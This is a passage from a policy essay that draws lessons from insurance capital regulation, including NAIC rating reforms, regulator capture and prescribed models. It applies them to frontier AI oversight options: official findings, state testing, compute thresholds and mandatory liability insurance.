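Insurers also took more risk in the assets that the reform favoured. According to Becker and Opp, investment-grade securities made up 92.5 percent of insurers' purchases of new commercial mortgage securities by value before the reform, but only 47 percent in the two years after it. For corporate bonds, which kept the old rule, the share fell only from 91.3 to 89.1 percent.

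Speculative-grade securities rose from 22 percent of insurers' mortgage portfolios in 2009 to 34 percent by 2015, while their share of other assets stayed at about 5 percent. Becker and colleagues attribute most of the increase to insurers keeping old securities. Because few new mortgage securities came to market, they consider the added risk from new purchases modest. The earlier paper by Becker and Opp put more emphasis on new purchases, but its data covered only the first years after the reform.

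The regulators' decision can be defended, because the old rule would have required far more capital just when insurers were losing money and investors were reluctant to supply it. The NAIC had no way to make exceptions for individual companies, so lowering the requirement for everyone may have been the only way to avoid many failures. The mortgage market later recovered strongly, though Becker and Opp point out that this could have been luck.

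But this argument supports temporary relief for securities that insurers already owned. The regulators made the relief permanent and extended it to new purchases. Retirement Income Journal describes how insurers owned by private equity firms took advantage of what began as an emergency measure. A countercyclical buffer also provides relief in a slump, but banks have to build it up first.

The largest insurers gained most from the reform. Those that benefited averaged $10 billion in assets, compared with $1.7 billion for the others. This fits the suspicion that the industry shaped the reform, but large life insurers also held more mortgage securities, so they would have gained from almost any relief. Becker and Opp suggest that a bias toward lenient rules can arise without deliberate lobbying. Companies will point out a rule that regulators accidentally made too strict, but they have no reason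 to complain about one that is too lenient.

An AI regulator could guard against this by applying the old and new measures to the same models before switching. If five developers had extra security duties under the old rating and only two would have them under the new measure, the regulator would have to explain why the other three no longer needed those duties. It should also set the new threshold before it knows which developers would be exempt.

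### An official's own finding

AI law could treat ratings as evidence and let an official decide the legal consequence, as the EU does with designation and the FRONTIER Act would do with the Commerce Secretary's written finding. An official can ask why three ways of scoring the same test gave three different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas an automatic rule would use one of them. A developer also gains less from a lenient rating if that rating can't remove a duty on its own.

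The main objection is that officials have interests too. *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation* (2022) found that state insurance commissioners who later took jobs in the industry had been more lenient than others. Before the 2008 crisis, states with such commissioners let insurers overstate their solvency by up to $6 billion. The future job may not have caused the leniency, since people who sympathise with an industry may also be more likely to join it, but the insurers got a more lenient regulator either way. AI developers can offer officials very well-paid jobs too.

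An official with too few expert staff may also follow the rating almost every time, which would make the trigger automatic in practice, but slower than one that the rating sets off directly.

A deadline and a duty to give reasons would help with both problems. If an IVO reported that a model had crossed a danger threshold, the official could have 14 days to accept or reject the finding in writing, with a public summary and a right of appeal to a court. The official would have to respond to every such finding but could still reject one based on a bad test. Banning officials from working for a developer for some years after leaving office would reduce the temptation to be lenient, though it might make experts harder to recruit.

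### The regulator's own tests

A public institute could run the tests itself, as the UK AI Security Institute already does without a legal trigger. Developers couldn't choose a lenient tester, and the institute could use classified information about weapons or cyberattacks that a private IVO might not receive. But it would need a large technical staff and would have to compete with the companies it tests to hire them.

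A single official test can also make a whole industry repeat the same mistakes. *Regulator Model-Implied Beliefs* (Chaudhary, 2026) studies an interest-rate model that US regulators have required life insurers to use since 2017 when calculating certain reserves. The regulators prescribed it to get more accurate assumptions than insurers had been choosing. The model forecast interest rates at least as well as professional forecasters, but it shared their errors, such as reacting too little to news.

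Insurers adjusted their investments to suit the model. Those with more business under the new rule shifted towards longer-term bonds, and the average duration of their portfolios, a measure of sensitivity to interest rates, rose from 6.7 to 7.8 years. Chaudhary found that insurers even changed their portfolios after jumps in the model's interest rate that contained no information. The model rounds its long-run rate to the nearest quarter of a percentage point, so an increase in the underlying figure from 4.37 to 4.38 percent moves the assumption from 4.25 to 4.5.

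In AI, the equivalent would be developers all preparing their models for the same official test and leaving the same dangers unexamined. An official tester could reduce this risk by changing its tasks often. It could also copy the better part of the NAIC's reform by commissioning tests from several outside groups, paying for them with public money and keeping control of the legal threshold. It would still need enough experts to recognise a bad test.

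### Compute thresholds alone

A law could drop ratings and base every duty on training compute. Developers would then have no rater to influence and little to dispute.

A compute threshold has the same flaw as giving every company loan the same risk weight. A developer that spent heavily on safeguards would have the same duties as a careless one with a model of the same size. Compute is also a loose proxy for danger, as METR's investigation of Anthropic suggested.

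Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a crude rule that takes effect is better than a precise one that never does. This is a good argument for basic duties such as incident reporting and security, which cost little compared with a large training run, but a poor one for suspending a model, because the number of operations used in training is a weak indicator of whether the model is about to cause harm.

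### Mandatory liability insurance

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead of hiring IVOs. The developer also pays the insurer, but the insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk, so it has a reason to check carefully.

Insurance could also make a developer take account of damage it could not pay for. Suppose a developer with $10 billion of assets has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage. It can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year. A safeguard that costs $200 million a year and halves the risk would save it only $50 million a year. If an insurer covered the full damage and charged a premium equal to the expected loss, the safeguard would cut the annual premium from $500 million to $250 million, saving the developer more than the safeguard costs.

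This works only if the insurer can tell that the safeguard reduces the risk. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, is fairly optimistic. He points out that insurers can test a live AI system cheaply, which they can't do with a nuclear plant. Early nuclear insurers still estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude. A government report of the time estimated one per 20,000 years. Even crude premiums based on a developer's size and activity would make the developer pay something for the risk it creates.

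Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though he did the research before he joined. The nuclear estimate is impressive, but it may not apply to AI, because a reactor stays much the same for decades while a developer may replace its best model within months. Insurers may also find it cheaper to defend lawsuits than to prevent harm. Trout acknowledges that some cyber insurers have paid lawyers who kept investigators' findings from the insured company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. He recommends disclosure rules, and liability for catastrophes without proof of fault, so that insurers would gain more from preventing harm than from disputing blame.

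For now, insurers are pulling back from covering AI. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed to exclude AI from their policies in 2026. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million in coverage, less than a third of the $1 billion in damage that counts as catastrophic under the FRONTIER Act. CSIS also cites an assessment that generative AI fails three standard tests of insurability, because the largest possible loss is too great, insurers can't estimate how often losses will occur, and they know too little about what their customers do.

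A law that required insurance under these conditions could ban frontier models by accident. It would also turn the insurer's decision into an outside rating with an automatic trigger, because a developer that couldn't get cover couldn't legally operate. That trigger would probably be pro-cyclical, since insurers tend to offer cover readily after quiet years and withdraw it after a disaster. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion, insurers restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. According to Trout, major construction projects and commercial aviation stopped because bank loans often required such insurance, and the government had to step in. An AI catastrophe caused by one careless developer could similarly leave careful developers without cover.

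Trout's preferred remedy is a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that the AI companies would own together. Each would have a reason to watch the others, since all of them would pay for an accident. If they didn't form one, the government could require them to buy insurance and make insurers offer it through a joint pool, as some nuclear insurers do. Large companies such as Google and Microsoft already insure some risks through their own subsidiaries. A mandate would have to rule this out for catastrophic risk, or developers would be assessing themselves again.

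A mutual with six members can't spread a $50 billion loss very far, and all six might be short of money after a disaster that frightened investors. CSIS therefore suggests that Congress prepare a federal backstop for losses beyond what private insurers can bear, modelled on the one for nuclear power. This would keep cover available in a slump, but it would also weaken the reason for using insurers as assessors. If an insurer paid the first $1 billion of damage and the government paid the rest, the insurer would lose no more from a $50 billion catastrophe than from a $1 billion accident. If the insurer also paid 5 percent of the damage above $1 billion, it would lose $3.45 billion in the catastrophe. It would then have more reason to prevent the worst outcomes, but it would need more capital to sell the policy, and fewer insurers might offer one.
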